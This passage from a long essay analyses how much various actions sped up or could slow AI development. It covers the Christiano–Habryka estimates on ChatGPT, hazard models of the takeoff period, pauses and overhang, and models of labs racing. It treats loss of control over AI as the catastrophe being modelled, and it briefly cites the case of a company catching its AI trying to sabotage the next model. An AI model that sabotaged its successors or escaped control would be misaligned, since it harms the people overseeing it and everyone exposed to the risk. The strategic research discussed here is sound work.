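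The calculation assumes that the increase is permanent. A single year of extra money would still produce some lasting discoveries and data centres, but later budgets would return to what they would have been. It also assumes that 5% more money buys 5% more computing power, although some of the money may only raise salaries and chip prices, and that investment then keeps growing at the same rate as before. Christiano mentioned several of these complications, including diminishing returns, the importance of skilled people and how much growth in investment drives further growth.

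Habryka expected the new money to aim at AGI more directly than most AI spending, so he counted each dollar as shortening timelines 3 to 5 times as much. Multiplying Christiano's estimate of 1 to 2 weeks by 3 to 5 gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka's own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks, because he also thought the money would attract more money, and he gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to competition. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have made a difference of 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka remarked that the two estimates weren't enormously far apart.

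Both estimates depend on Habryka's total for AI investment, which another commenter thought was too high. He doubted that the big companies could use so much money so quickly, and guessed they would spend about $50 billion between them. If that were the total, $10 billion would be a 20% increase and would bring the date forward by nearly seven weeks. But a total that small would leave out much of the spending on ordinary applications that Habryka's multiplier discounts, so it would also need a smaller multiplier.

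### Fundamentals or accidents

The argument over $10 billion reflected a disagreement about what drives technology. Christiano tends to believe that fundamentals matter more, so that if one company doesn't reveal what language models can do, another soon will. He thinks Habryka sees progress as more random and more dependent on particular events.

Christiano also thought that Habryka's way of assigning credit would produce impossible totals. AI investment in 2023 depended on many other things, such as the existence of OpenAI, Microsoft's willingness to invest, the surprising effectiveness of transformers and Google's early decision not to scale up language models aggressively. If each gets credit for a huge change in investment, the total far exceeds how much investment could have varied. He wrote that these causes together explain "100% of the variance in AI investment, not 100000%".

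Habryka tried to show that his figure was within the limit. He guessed that AI investment could vary by about 50% from year to year, and that half of this variation depended on which products took off. By that estimate, products accounted for $50–125 billion of the variation. ChatGPT's $10 billion was 8–20% of that, which he thought reasonable for by far the biggest AI product in years.

Christiano then corrected his own argument in Habryka's favour. Independent events partly cancel out, because some raise investment and others lower it, so he should add their variances (the squares of their typical sizes) rather than the sizes themselves. If investment typically ends up $100 billion above or below what people expected, 100 independent events that each move it by $10 billion could explain the difference, because 100 × 10² = 100², whereas simple addition would allow only ten.

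Even truthful claims can add up to more than this limit when the events depend on one another. Another commenter gave the example of two founders, neither of whom would have started their company alone. Each can truthfully claim to have caused the whole company, so their claims add up to twice its effect. In the earlier example of the three chatbot teams, the claims added up to zero because any team could have replaced the others. Christiano's limit is a good check on a long list of independent claims, but it can't show that any particular one is wrong.

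### Would someone else soon have done it?

Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a reply to Christiano from a London AI safety company, challenges the claim that someone else would soon have developed RLHF. Conjecture argues that markets are efficient only when many well-informed people compete, and that before ChatGPT few researchers worked at the cutting edge of AI and they felt little commercial pressure. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets a model to reason in steps. Although the technique is valuable and easy to use, most of the field learned of it a few years after a small circle of people around the game AI Dungeon did, and AI companies only then began to train models to do it.

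Conjecture also argues that doing the work early does harm even if somebody else would have done it eventually. It says that progress looks exponential for a long time, so a small speedup at the beginning has large effects later, and that these speedups soon add up if every safety researcher makes the same excuse. The point about adding up is sound. If 100 researchers each bring AI three days closer, and their efforts don't overlap, together they bring it ten months closer.

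The point about exponential growth is weaker. If a push makes AI 5% more advanced and growth continues at the same rate, AI stays 5% more advanced and reaches every later milestone 13 days early, even though the absolute difference in capability grows. The number of days increases only if the push also speeds up growth, for example by attracting investors, and it falls if others catch up.

Another critic replied that if, as Christiano argued, people would have developed RLHF anyway, then his work on it did neither good nor harm. Christiano answered that doing things sooner still matters, and that this is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. By the same logic, he said, scaling up language models would have no effect either, since people would eventually have done it for other reasons. He therefore accepts that his work brought the date forward, but argues that the effect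 was small and that an early start on the next safety problem was worth more. He conceded that most of the follow-up work on RLHF hadn't gone well with GPT-3, so safety researchers could have worked on something else first.

He suggested asking how many dollars an event brought forward and by how long, rather than whether somebody else would have done the same thing. He expected that without ChatGPT the public would probably have noticed the progress when GPT-4 came out, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. On his estimates, not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed the public's surprise by about 15 weeks but AGI by only 1 to 4 weeks, because the field would have made up most of the delay.

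### Days, months or years

The evidence supports an effect of days for one researcher, even a prominent one, and of weeks or perhaps a few months for one product launch. The effect of the safety movement as a whole could be anything from months to several years, depending on whether the movement caused a one-time increase in AI investment or made investment grow faster.

Suppose transformative AI is six years away. A one-off 10% increase in computing power brings it 25 days closer. Raising the growth rate of computing power by a tenth, from 4.1-fold to 4.7-fold a year, brings it six and a half months closer. Whitfill and colleagues estimated the effect of slower growth by comparing OpenAI's own projections of its spending on computing power, which grow more slowly from about 2028, with a continuation of the 2018–2025 trend. With the slower growth, they forecast that AI able to complete a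 month-long software task half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI able to do it 80% of the time arrives seven years later than on the trend. These forecasts assume that the relationship between computing power and ability stays the same, and that AI doesn't begin to improve its own algorithms so quickly that chips stop being the limit.

People who worried about AI could have brought the date forward by years if they persuaded the industry to start scaling up language models years before it otherwise would have. Mertens and colleagues found that computing power drives the frontier, but that doesn't rule this out, because companies still had to decide to buy the chips. Nobody has measured whether companies needed to see GPT-3 and ChatGPT first, or whether cheaper chips and growing profits would have been enough to start the boom within a year or two anyway.

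The movement's own guesses vary widely. In 2023, one person on its forums put the total speed-up at around five years. Another argued that even a ten-year head start on AGI research would have brought AGI less than four years closer, because researchers who started later would have had cheaper chips and caught up quickly. More recently, someone thought it plausible that AGI would take another five to ten years if the three leading labs stopped now, but that guess doesn't cover what would have happened if the labs had never been founded.

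Bringing the date forward by several years requires a very large difference in resources. At 4.1-fold growth a year, being three years ahead means having about 69 times as much computing power. The movement could have put the field that far ahead for a while, especially when few others were trying to scale up language models. But transformative AI would arrive three years earlier only if the whole lead lasted until it arrived.

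In 2023 Christiano told Patel that he didn't expect such differences to last in full. He guessed that if AI development slowed by a year, the field would later recover between half and two-thirds of that year, because it would have more easy discoveries left to make. If a head start shrinks in the same proportion, a movement that had put AI three years ahead by 2023 would bring transformative AI 12 to 18 months closer.

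## What a month earlier or later is worth

Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT brought AGI one to four weeks closer. The harm from this depends on which weeks the world lost. In 2018 few people worked on AI safety, and they had nothing like today's language models to study, so losing a week then meant losing a small amount of early research. Losing a week while companies are building AI that could escape human control may mean losing much more research, because by then there should be more safety researchers, they can test the dangerous systems directly, and AI can do part of the work.

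### Moving the path and shortening the takeoff

Suppose extra money in 2018 makes every later milestone arrive three months sooner, including AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. The takeoff period between those two milestones still lasts 18 months. Now suppose instead that nothing changes before the takeoff period, but companies then get more chips than they expected and finish it in 15 months. The last milestone arrives three months sooner in both cases. With the extra money, safety researchers lose three months of ordinary work, but with the extra chips, they lose three of the 18 months when the most dangerous systems exist and researchers can still do something about them.

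Losing three months early on can remove more safety work than it seems to, depending on why the safety field grows. Suppose 50 people worked on safety in 2018 and 1,000 will when the takeoff period begins. If people join because impressive AI alarms them, the field grows along with AI, and losing three months in 2018 removes three months of work by 50 people, or about 12 person-years. If the field instead grows at its own pace, as people finish their training and funders raise money, it has three months less to grow before every later milestone. The loss by the start of the takeoff period is then three months of work by about 1,000 people, or 250 person-years.

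Some actions both move the path and shorten the takeoff. If the growth of computing power speeds up by a tenth, which brought transformative AI six and a half months closer in the earlier example, companies also get through the takeoff faster. An 18-month takeoff shrinks to about 17.3 months under the model described next, if computing power would otherwise grow fourfold a year. A one-off increase in computing power only moves the path, because companies enter the takeoff sooner but with the same computing power as they otherwise would.

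### A model of the takeoff period

In November 2026, the economist Li Gan published a comparison of racing labs based on a model of one lab going through the takeoff period. The model connects computing power, capability, safety knowledge and hazard. Hazard is the monthly rate of catastrophe, here meaning a loss of control over AI, given that none has occurred yet.

The lab's computing power doubles every six months whatever the lab decides to do, so it grows eightfold over 18 months. At full speed, the lab uses 50% of its computing power to make AI more capable, 5% to do safety research and 45% to serve customers.

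Gan measures capability on a scale from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. Research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so eightfold growth in computing power makes research 2.8 times as fast. Better AI also speeds up research, because AI does much of the research and a system at the top of the scale works ten times as fast as one at the bottom. That multiplies the 2.8 by ten, so research ends up 28 times as fast as it began. The lab takes about 15 months to get halfway up the scale and three months to do the rest.

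When a lab spends the usual 5% of its computing power on safety, each month of research cuts the hazard of every later system by 8.3%, so the hazard of a given system halves about every eight months. Spending more computing power on safety has a limited effect. Half of the learning needs none, because the lab learns some things just by watching its systems in use, and the other half grows with the square root of the share spent on safety. A lab that spent all its computing power on safety research would learn only 2.7 times as fast.

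The hazard itself has two sources. State hazard is the danger of having a system of a given capability in use, and it builds up for as long as the system stays in use. Step hazard is the danger of moving up to a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far the lab moves up the scale and not on how fast. Safety knowledge reduces both in the same proportion:

- hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e^(−safety knowledge)
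- chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−cumulative hazard)

Cumulative hazard is the monthly hazard added up over the whole takeoff period. It isn't a probability, so it can be greater than 1. For example, a 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386.

### When a month helps and when it hurts

Slowing down gives the lab more safety knowledge by the time it reaches each stronger system, but it also keeps a dangerous system in use for more months. The value of a month is the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay, and it can be negative.

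Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works this out for a pause. Suppose the lab stops improving capability for a short time, keeps up its usual safety research and then carries on exactly as it would have done. In symbols:

- value of a month = m × A − w

Here m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the remaining hazard and w is the monthly hazard of keeping the present system. At the start of the takeoff period, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so the month is worth 0.117. His formulas give a different balance at later dates.

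| Month in which the pause begins | Later hazard removed | Hazard of standing still | Value of the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.002 | +0.117 |
| 12 | 0.106 | 0.018 | +0.088 |
| 15 | 0.090 | 0.051 | +0.039 |
| 17 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The value of a pause turns negative just before month 16. By then the lab is running a very dangerous system, and little future danger remains for new knowledge to reduce. If the lab moves its research computing power into safety during the pause, it learns about twice as fast, and a pause helps until month 16.7. If it sends all its computing power to customers instead, a pause helps only until month 14.8.

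A month of delay is also harmful if safety research achieves nothing, because the lab then spends longer exposed to danger. The same is true if using weak AI is as dangerous as using strong AI and moving from one to the other carries no danger of its own. Reaching strong AI later then has no benefit, and a slower lab takes longer to get through the danger.

That reasoning depends on the danger ending. Gan stops counting the danger when AI surpasses human experts in every field, because he assumes that such an AI, if people still control it, can help make its successors safe. If the danger continued after that point, reaching it sooner would offer less protection, and delay would be worth more than his figures suggest.

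### From hazard to probability

Gan's main estimate is for a lab that slows down slightly throughout the takeoff period instead of pausing. In Gan's calibration, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, one extra month is worth 8.3%, meaning that it lowers cumulative hazard by 0.083. The extra knowledge lowers hazard by 0.108, and the extra exposure raises it by about 0.026. (A month of safety research also removes 8.3% of later hazard, but the match is a coincidence.) If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, an extra month is worth 1.7%.

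These figures are in units of cumulative hazard, not percentage points of risk. Lowering cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 1.303 lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 72.8%, so the month is worth about 2.2 percentage points. The other cases convert the same way.

| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Value of a month, as cumulative hazard | Fall in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
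| 75% | 8.3% | 2.2 points |
| 25% | 1.7% | 1.3 points |
| 10% | 0.63% | 0.6 points |
| 5% | 0.31% | 0.3 points |

Measured in hazard, a month is worth five times as much when the chance of catastrophe is 75% as when it is 25%, but measured in probability, it is worth less than twice as much. This is because when catastrophe is very likely, avoiding one danger often just means that another one causes a catastrophe later.

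In every row, a month's delay removes about 6% of the cumulative hazard, and the reader has to decide how large that hazard is. Gan did not measure the 6%, which comes from his calibration. He took the 18-month takeoff, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the number of companies from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. *How to pace the US frontier* offers them "for the sake of example" and says its authors are highly uncertain about both takeoff speed and the difficulty of making AI safe. The same example puts the risk at about 40% if outside assessors judge each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treats that 40% as if it came from a 12-month pause at the start, and uses it to calculate how productive safety research must be. He chose several other inputs himself, including that three-quarters of the danger comes in the upper half of the capability scale. He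 says the inputs are illustrative and not estimates. The 25% is a forecasting group's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5–10%.

Surprisingly, a shorter takeoff doesn't make a month more valuable. If the takeoff lasts nine months and the risk is still 75%, a month is worth only about 4.6%, because the same danger falls within half the time and each extra month of exposure adds more risk. More productive safety research doesn't make a month more valuable either, at least at full speed. Each month then removes a larger share of the danger ahead, but there is less danger left to remove.

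Case A used a much lower figure, 1.5 points of risk for each year lost, or about 0.125 points a month. Gan's figures for a month in the takeoff period are 10 to 17 times as high. If the one to four weeks that Christiano estimated ChatGPT took came from the years before the takeoff, their loss added 0.03 to 0.12 points by the case A figure. If they came from the takeoff itself, it added about 0.5 to 2 points on the 75% assumption. Whether the weeks came from before or during the takeoff therefore matters more than how many there were, even though Christiano and Habryka disagreed about the number by a factor of four or more.

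The same figures show why faster growth in computing power could do more harm than a one-off increase. Six and a half months lost before the takeoff would be worth about 0.8 points, and the three weeks lost during it would be worth another 0.9 to 1.4.

### Early or late in the takeoff

The AI Futures Project, whose example Gan used, disagrees with his table about which months are best. It wants most of the slowing to come late in the takeoff, when going too fast is most dangerous and AI is capable enough to help with safety. Its researchers therefore criticise rules that hold capability research to a fixed share of computing power, because such rules add most of their extra time while AI is still fairly weak.

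Early months are worth more in Gan's analysis because he assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout and that its results still apply to much stronger systems. He also tests what happens without those assumptions, using a 12-month pause in which the lab moves its research computing power into safety and afterwards keeps to its old pace. At the start of the takeoff period, that pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, the start is still the best time to pause. If half of what researchers learn goes out of date as AI improves, the best time moves to about month two, with almost no gain from waiting. Gan finds a clear reason to wait only when both are true. The best time is then month nine, when the pause lowers the risk to 27%, compared with 30% for pausing at the start.

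The hazard of standing still also depends on whether the lab keeps using its latest system. The AI Futures Project says that a company that catches its AI trying to sabotage the next model should stop using that AI until the company has a good fix. If the lab could do that for the whole pause, much of the hazard would disappear, and late months would be worth more than the table shows. But researchers would lose the help of their best AI, and that help is part of the reason for pausing late.

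### Overhang

In Stein-Perlman's example of a rule that lapses, slowing down early made the later, more valuable period shorter. Christiano defended RLHF with a similar argument. He said that if researchers had avoided the method, people would have kept underestimating what language models could do, and progress would have been slower for a while and then more abrupt once they noticed. This kind of overhang comes from what people believe, so it is harder to measure than one that comes from unused chips and money.

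Christiano guesses that the field would recover half to two-thirds of a year's slowdown. If it lost 12 months of progress early and made up 6 to 8 of them during the takeoff, the slowdown would add 12 months before the takeoff and remove 6 to 8 months from it. That does net harm if a month in the takeoff is worth more than two early months, and on the figures above it is worth at least ten. By the same reasoning, speeding up AI early may do some good by making the takeoff slower.

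But the argument holds only if the recovery comes late. If the public had noticed the progress when GPT-4 came out, as Christiano expected, most of the catching up would have happened in 2023, when a month still mattered less, and the takeoff period would have been about as long as before. And if the investors whom ChatGPT attracted made computing power grow faster for years, the release used up one overhang but also shortened the takeoff in another way.

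Overhang is easier to calculate for a pause during takeoff. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion paper by Gan, explains that computing power keeps growing while a lab waits, so the lab resumes with more of it. After a year's pause at the start of takeoff, the lab has four times as much. If it again spends half on capability research, Gan's formulas give a takeoff of 11.2 months instead of 18. The pause therefore delays the end of takeoff by only about five months, so the lab recovers 57% of the year, close to the middle of Christiano's range.

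A pause can still be well worth it. In one version, Gan has the lab pause for a year near the start and put its research computing power into safety, then return to using half for capability. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 20%, even with the faster progress afterwards. The lab can also avoid speeding up. After a year's growth, it needs only an eighth of its computing power to keep its original pace and can use the rest for safety or customers. So the overhang does harm only if the lab uses it, though a lab with rivals close behind may feel it has no choice.

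These results probably understate the danger of overhang. Gan's step hazard is the same whether the lab climbs the scale in a month or a year. If fast progress is itself dangerous because it leaves no time to notice and respond to problems, then a pause followed by a sprint is worse than he calculates. Bostrom worries about this too, and points out that people who skip the years of living with weaker AI can't learn from them.

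### Better safety research on better AI

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives another reason to hurry early on. Before AGI exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with their research. He expects very rapid safety progress for some weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year, then several years at roughly the pre-AGI rate, and very little after that.

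So in many of the cases he models, he advises developing AGI quickly and then pausing before deploying it widely. The best pause often lasts from a few months to a few years. In one case, AGI would normally be five years away, but the best plan is to deploy it after 1.3 years, including the pause. People give up years of slow safety research so that they can sooner reach the months when it goes faster.

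Speeding up AI to reach a useful pause at AGI makes things worse if nobody then pauses. Bostrom thinks the time until AGI is hard to change because competition is so intense, and that company leaders or governments may have more choice about a pause afterwards. But the same competition may still exist when AGI arrives, and it could prevent a pause then too.

He lists several ways a pause can go wrong. For example, if it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. The AI Futures Project expects an early, moderate slowdown to make later ones easier, because governments and companies will have practised and set a precedent. An early slowdown could plausibly have either effect, depending on whether people think it achieved anything.

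### Other dangers and the cost in lives

Delay also leaves the world exposed for longer to dangers that advanced AI might reduce, such as war and engineered diseases. Damon Binder modelled this trade-off in 2021 in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. In his model, the best time to deploy AGI is when further delay would add as much risk from other dangers as it would remove from AI. Suppose other dangers carry a 0.3% chance of ending humanity each year, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year. If the AI risk is 20%, waiting a year removes 2 percentage points, so the delay is clearly worthwhile. At 3%, waiting a year removes only 0.3 points, which matches the risk from other dangers, so there is no reason to wait longer. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent.

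At that rate, other dangers add only 0.025 points a month, far less than the 0.3 to 2.2 points in the table above. They are a stronger argument against waiting decades than for hurrying through the takeoff. The exception is danger from AI that already exists. If near-AGI systems let more people build biological weapons, as Bostrom fears they might, the monthly risk could be much higher just when a pause would otherwise be most useful.

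His main argument for speed is that it could save people who are alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly five million a month, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He supposes the average person has 40 years left without it and would have about 1,400 with it, because people would stop ageing. On those assumptions, launching it immediately gives people a longer life on average than never launching it, unless the risk of killing everyone is above 97%.

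On Bostrom's assumptions, about 0.2% of people die each month, so a month's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI enough to make up for the people who die before they can benefit. If the risk is 30%, the delay has to lower it by about 0.14 percentage points. An early month in case A lowers it by 0.125 points, which is just short of that, while a month in Gan's takeoff period lowers it by several times as much. If people discount the future by 3% a year, the required reduction falls to about 0.06 points, and if life after AGI is also twice as good as life now, it rises to about 0.19. So even for someone who cares only about people alive today, an early month of delay is close to break-even and a month during the takeoff is usually worthwhile. That fits Bostrom's advice to move quickly at first and slow down at the end.

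If future generations also count, a much smaller reduction in the risk of extinction justifies a month's delay. If humanity could survive for another million years, a month is less than a ten-millionth of that time, so almost any reduction in the risk is enough. Bostrom deliberately left future generations out of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, he said he would not argue that considering only existing people is the correct approach, or the one he would endorse overall. Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless treats the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The paper concludes that high risks are often worth accepting, but Bostrom also says that it doesn't imply any particular policy by itself.

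### The case for a verified slowdown

The AI Futures Project wants far more time than Bostrom's short pause. Its *AI 2040* recommends, rather than forecasts, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The plan therefore aims to lengthen the dangerous period, and the later date is partly a result of that.

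The governments would agree to what the plan calls a "verified slowdown", in which each side can check that the other is complying. Companies would keep developing AI, but slowly, and would publish all their research except the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) so that outsiders could check their work. Publishing would also give companies less reason to do secret capability research, since their rivals would get the results. In a follow-up post about what the United States could do alone, the AI Futures Project estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. A national slowdown could therefore gain about a year, while an international one could gain years or even decades.

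Whether ten years are worth so much more than one depends on how long safety research stays productive. Gan fitted a rate at which hazard halves every eight months to a one-year pause. That rate can't credibly be extended to ten years, where it would imply that a given system becomes about 30,000 times safer. Bostrom expects progress to become very slow after the first few years with AGI, and if he is right, most of the benefit comes early in the decade. Kokotajlo's case also includes benefits that don't depend on technical research, such as giving governments and the public time to prepare.

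The overhang would be much larger after a long slowdown than after a year's pause. If computing power kept growing fourfold a year for five years while nobody used it to improve AI, and the agreement then collapsed, Gan's formulas give a takeoff of about one month. The AI Futures Project calls the unused chips "dry tinder" and describes a plan for mutually assured compute destruction, under which each side would lose its chips if the deal broke down.

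By the planners' own estimates, that danger isn't remote. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that they give the plan a 3–15% chance of happening, and an agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously weakened within ten years. Friedman objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

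## How competitive pressure raises risk

The fear of being overtaken makes developers reluctant to slow down alone, and it can also lead them to cut safety work. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out the basic logic in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), which most later models of AI races cite.

### Safety and the size of the gap

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. It has three main ingredients:

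- Capability is a team's skill. Chance sets it somewhere between zero and a maximum, and the team can't change it.
- Safety is a number between 0 and 1 that each team chooses. If the team wins, it avoids disaster with that probability, so a winner with a safety of 0.4 has a 60% risk of disaster.
- Enmity, also between 0 and 1, is how much a team minds losing. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus the enmity if a rival wins safely. At an enmity of 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

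Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the gap between them is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the follower can win by choosing just under 0.4. Winning that way is worth almost 0.4 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the follower overtakes. If the leader chooses 0.4, the follower has to choose a level below 0.2 to win. That is worth slightly less than 0.2, while letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The follower no longer gains by overtaking, so 0.4 is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken.

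In symbols, the leader is secure at safety s if s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, where e is the enmity and Δ (delta) is the gap in capability. That gives:

- winner's safety = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1
- risk of disaster = 1 − Δ/e

In the example, the gap is 0.2, the enmity is 0.5 and the risk is 60%. Halving the gap to 0.1 raises the risk to 80%, and so does doubling the enmity to 1. Once the gap is as large as the enmity, the leader takes every precaution. The model has no dates, so these changes in risk come from competitive pressure alone.

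Adding teams raises the risk because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. With n teams, the average gap between the top two is the maximum capability divided by n + 1. The three authors were more surprised that information also raises the risk. The table gives the average risk when the maximum capability equals the enmity.

| Number of teams | Teams know nobody's capability, not even their own | Teams know everyone's capability |
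|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

Teams that know each other's progress abandon nearly all their precautions when they are almost tied. Teams without that information can't tell when they are almost tied, so they all choose the same moderate level of precaution.

By this logic, a new safety-minded lab raises the pressure by adding a competitor, and a product launch raises it if it shows everyone how close the leaders are. But a new lab could also lower the pressure if its rivals wouldn't much mind if it won, because that reduces the enmity.

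### What a lab needs before it will slow down

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* trade safety for a better chance of winning, but time plays no part. Gan adds time to the race by letting several labs go through his takeoff period at once. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. A lab will accept one more month of delay only if the value of a month, the cumulative hazard that the delay removes, is at least:

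Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The symbols stand for the following, with the values Gan uses:

- N is the number of labs, which is 3.
- r is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a reward is worth to a lab if it comes a month later. It is 0.25%.
- κ (kappa) is how much a head start helps a lab win the commercial prize. It is 0.075 a month, so being a year ahead multiplies a lab's odds against a given rival by 2.5.
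- π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake, which is 0.5. The rest is what they keep whoever wins.

Consider one lab deciding whether to arrive a month later. Waiting costs it 0.25%, and its worse odds of winning the prize cost it another 2.5%, for a total of 2.75%. If all three labs slowed down, they would remove the full value of a month from the hazard. But this lab runs only a third of the dangerous systems, so by slowing down alone it removes only a third as much. The delay is therefore worthwhile to the lab only if the full value of a month is three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. That total has three parts:

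- 0.25% for getting the reward later;
- 0.50% more because each lab considers only its own share of the danger;
- 7.5% for the prize, which is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5.

A rule that slows every lab equally leaves each lab's odds of winning unchanged, and the delay removes the whole hazard. The labs together would accept a month of delay for a cut of only 0.25%, one thirty-third of what a racing lab needs. The table shows how this affects their behaviour.

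| | Common rule | Two racing labs | Three racing labs | Four racing labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard cut needed to accept a month | 0.25% | 5.0% | 8.3% | 10.6% |
| Computing power spent on capability research | 0.06% | 11% | 50% | 95% |
| Length of takeoff, in months | 69 | 27.7 | 18 | 14.6 |
| Chance of catastrophe | 6% | 53% | 75% | 81% |

The three-lab column is mostly assumed. Its 18 months and 75% come from the AI Futures Project's example, and Gan chose κ so that three labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. The model shows how strong the pull of the prize would have to be for labs that understood the danger to race this fast. It doesn't show that the prize is why real labs would do so.

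The common rule would also nearly stop capability research, and its 6% chance of catastrophe depends on safety research remaining equally productive for almost six years. If the rule could delay the end of takeoff by at most a year, the best result would be a 30-month takeoff with a 47% chance of catastrophe. The rule is designed to maximise the labs' combined profits, which don't include everyone else's losses.

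### More labs, a smaller prize and better safety research

In case A, a new careful lab could add up to 1.25 points of risk through competitive pressure before it did net harm. In Gan's model, adding a fourth lab raises the chance of catastrophe by about six points. Part of that increase comes from finishing sooner, which is a date effect in case A. Gan also starts from a 75% risk, compared with 30% in case A, and his fourth lab is no more careful than the others. Still, his figures suggest that someone defending a new lab can't assume the pressure it adds is negligible.

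The result depends on how another lab affects the total danger. Gan assumes that the industry's hazard at any given speed is the same however many labs there are, so the six points come entirely from the labs' behaviour. If each lab instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, the incentive to win the prize is strongest with three labs and weakens with more. Labs may then do less research as others join, which is closer to Polborn's finding that competitors beyond the second make everyone less reckless. The total risk still rises with each lab Gan adds, up to five, because the number of dangerous systems grows.

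Making a head start less decisive helps about as much as having one fewer lab. If a year's head start multiplied a lab's odds by about 1.6 instead of 2.5, perhaps because customers could easily switch to a better model later, three labs would spend 29 months on the takeoff and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. That is slightly better than the result for two labs in the table.

Better safety research can make labs go faster. If it became 25% more productive and labs kept their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But going fast would then be less dangerous, so racing labs would raise the share of their computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 61%. The risk would fall only to 66%, which loses about a quarter of the benefit. The AI safety movement does much of the world's safety research, so it has reason to expect less from each discovery,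 though the research is still worth doing.

### How much of the danger comes from the prize

Without the prize, Gan's labs would spend 0.33% of their computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 12%. If the prize remained but each lab counted all the danger from its own research, they would spend 3.1%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 33%. So neither the prize nor the uncounted danger alone would produce a race in which labs spend close to 50%.

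The two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger needs three times as large a cut in hazard to make up for any private loss, including a worse chance at the prize. The prize's share of the extra risk therefore depends heavily on which cause Gan removes first, as in case C.

That share also depends on how dangerous the takeoff is. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed.

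| | 75% at full speed | 25% at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that a common rule removes | 69 points | 21 points |
| Prize's share of that, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Prize's share of that, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

At the lower risk, the prize for coming first is no longer the larger cause on average. If the risk is below about 12%, labs would spend half their computing power on capability research even without a prize, because they would lose more by waiting than from their own share of the danger. So someone who puts the risk at 5% or 10% should expect labs to hurry even if nobody cared who came first. Making the industry less competitive would then achieve little, and making each lab answer for the harm it could do to others would matter more.

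### When two firms will hold back

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share and keeps to it, but in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can speed up or slow down at any time after seeing what the other does. Each can therefore reward the other for slowing down or punish it for speeding up. Firms that race develop at full speed, while firms that pace keep development level with safety, which avoids the danger of getting ahead of it.

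Let g be the speed of safety as a fraction of the firms' full speed. A firm's profits grow at the rate α (alpha) if it goes at full speed while its rival stands still, and at the lower rate α − β if both go at full speed. The outcome depends on the hazard the firms would face by racing:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they can't keep up an agreement to pace.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may do either.
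- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing can last but a permanent race can't.

The first threshold is the growth both firms give up if they pace together. If the hazard is smaller than that, racing is more profitable for both. The second threshold is the growth one firm gives up if it slows down while its rival keeps racing. If the hazard is larger than that, a firm at the safety line would rather slow down, even alone, than follow its rival into danger.

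When the hazard is between the thresholds, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. For example, suppose α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, which puts the thresholds at 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms do better if both pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. If safety speeds up from 0.5 to 0.8 of the firms' full speed, the thresholds fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and the same hazard is above both, which rules out a permanent race.

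Faster safety progress therefore favours restraint in this model, because it raises the speed at which firms can develop without danger, so they lose less by staying within that limit. In Gan's model it makes labs speed up, because any given speed becomes less dangerous. Real safety research could have both effects. A method that only makes accidents less likely fits Gan's model better, while a test that shows when the next system is safe to build fits this one better.

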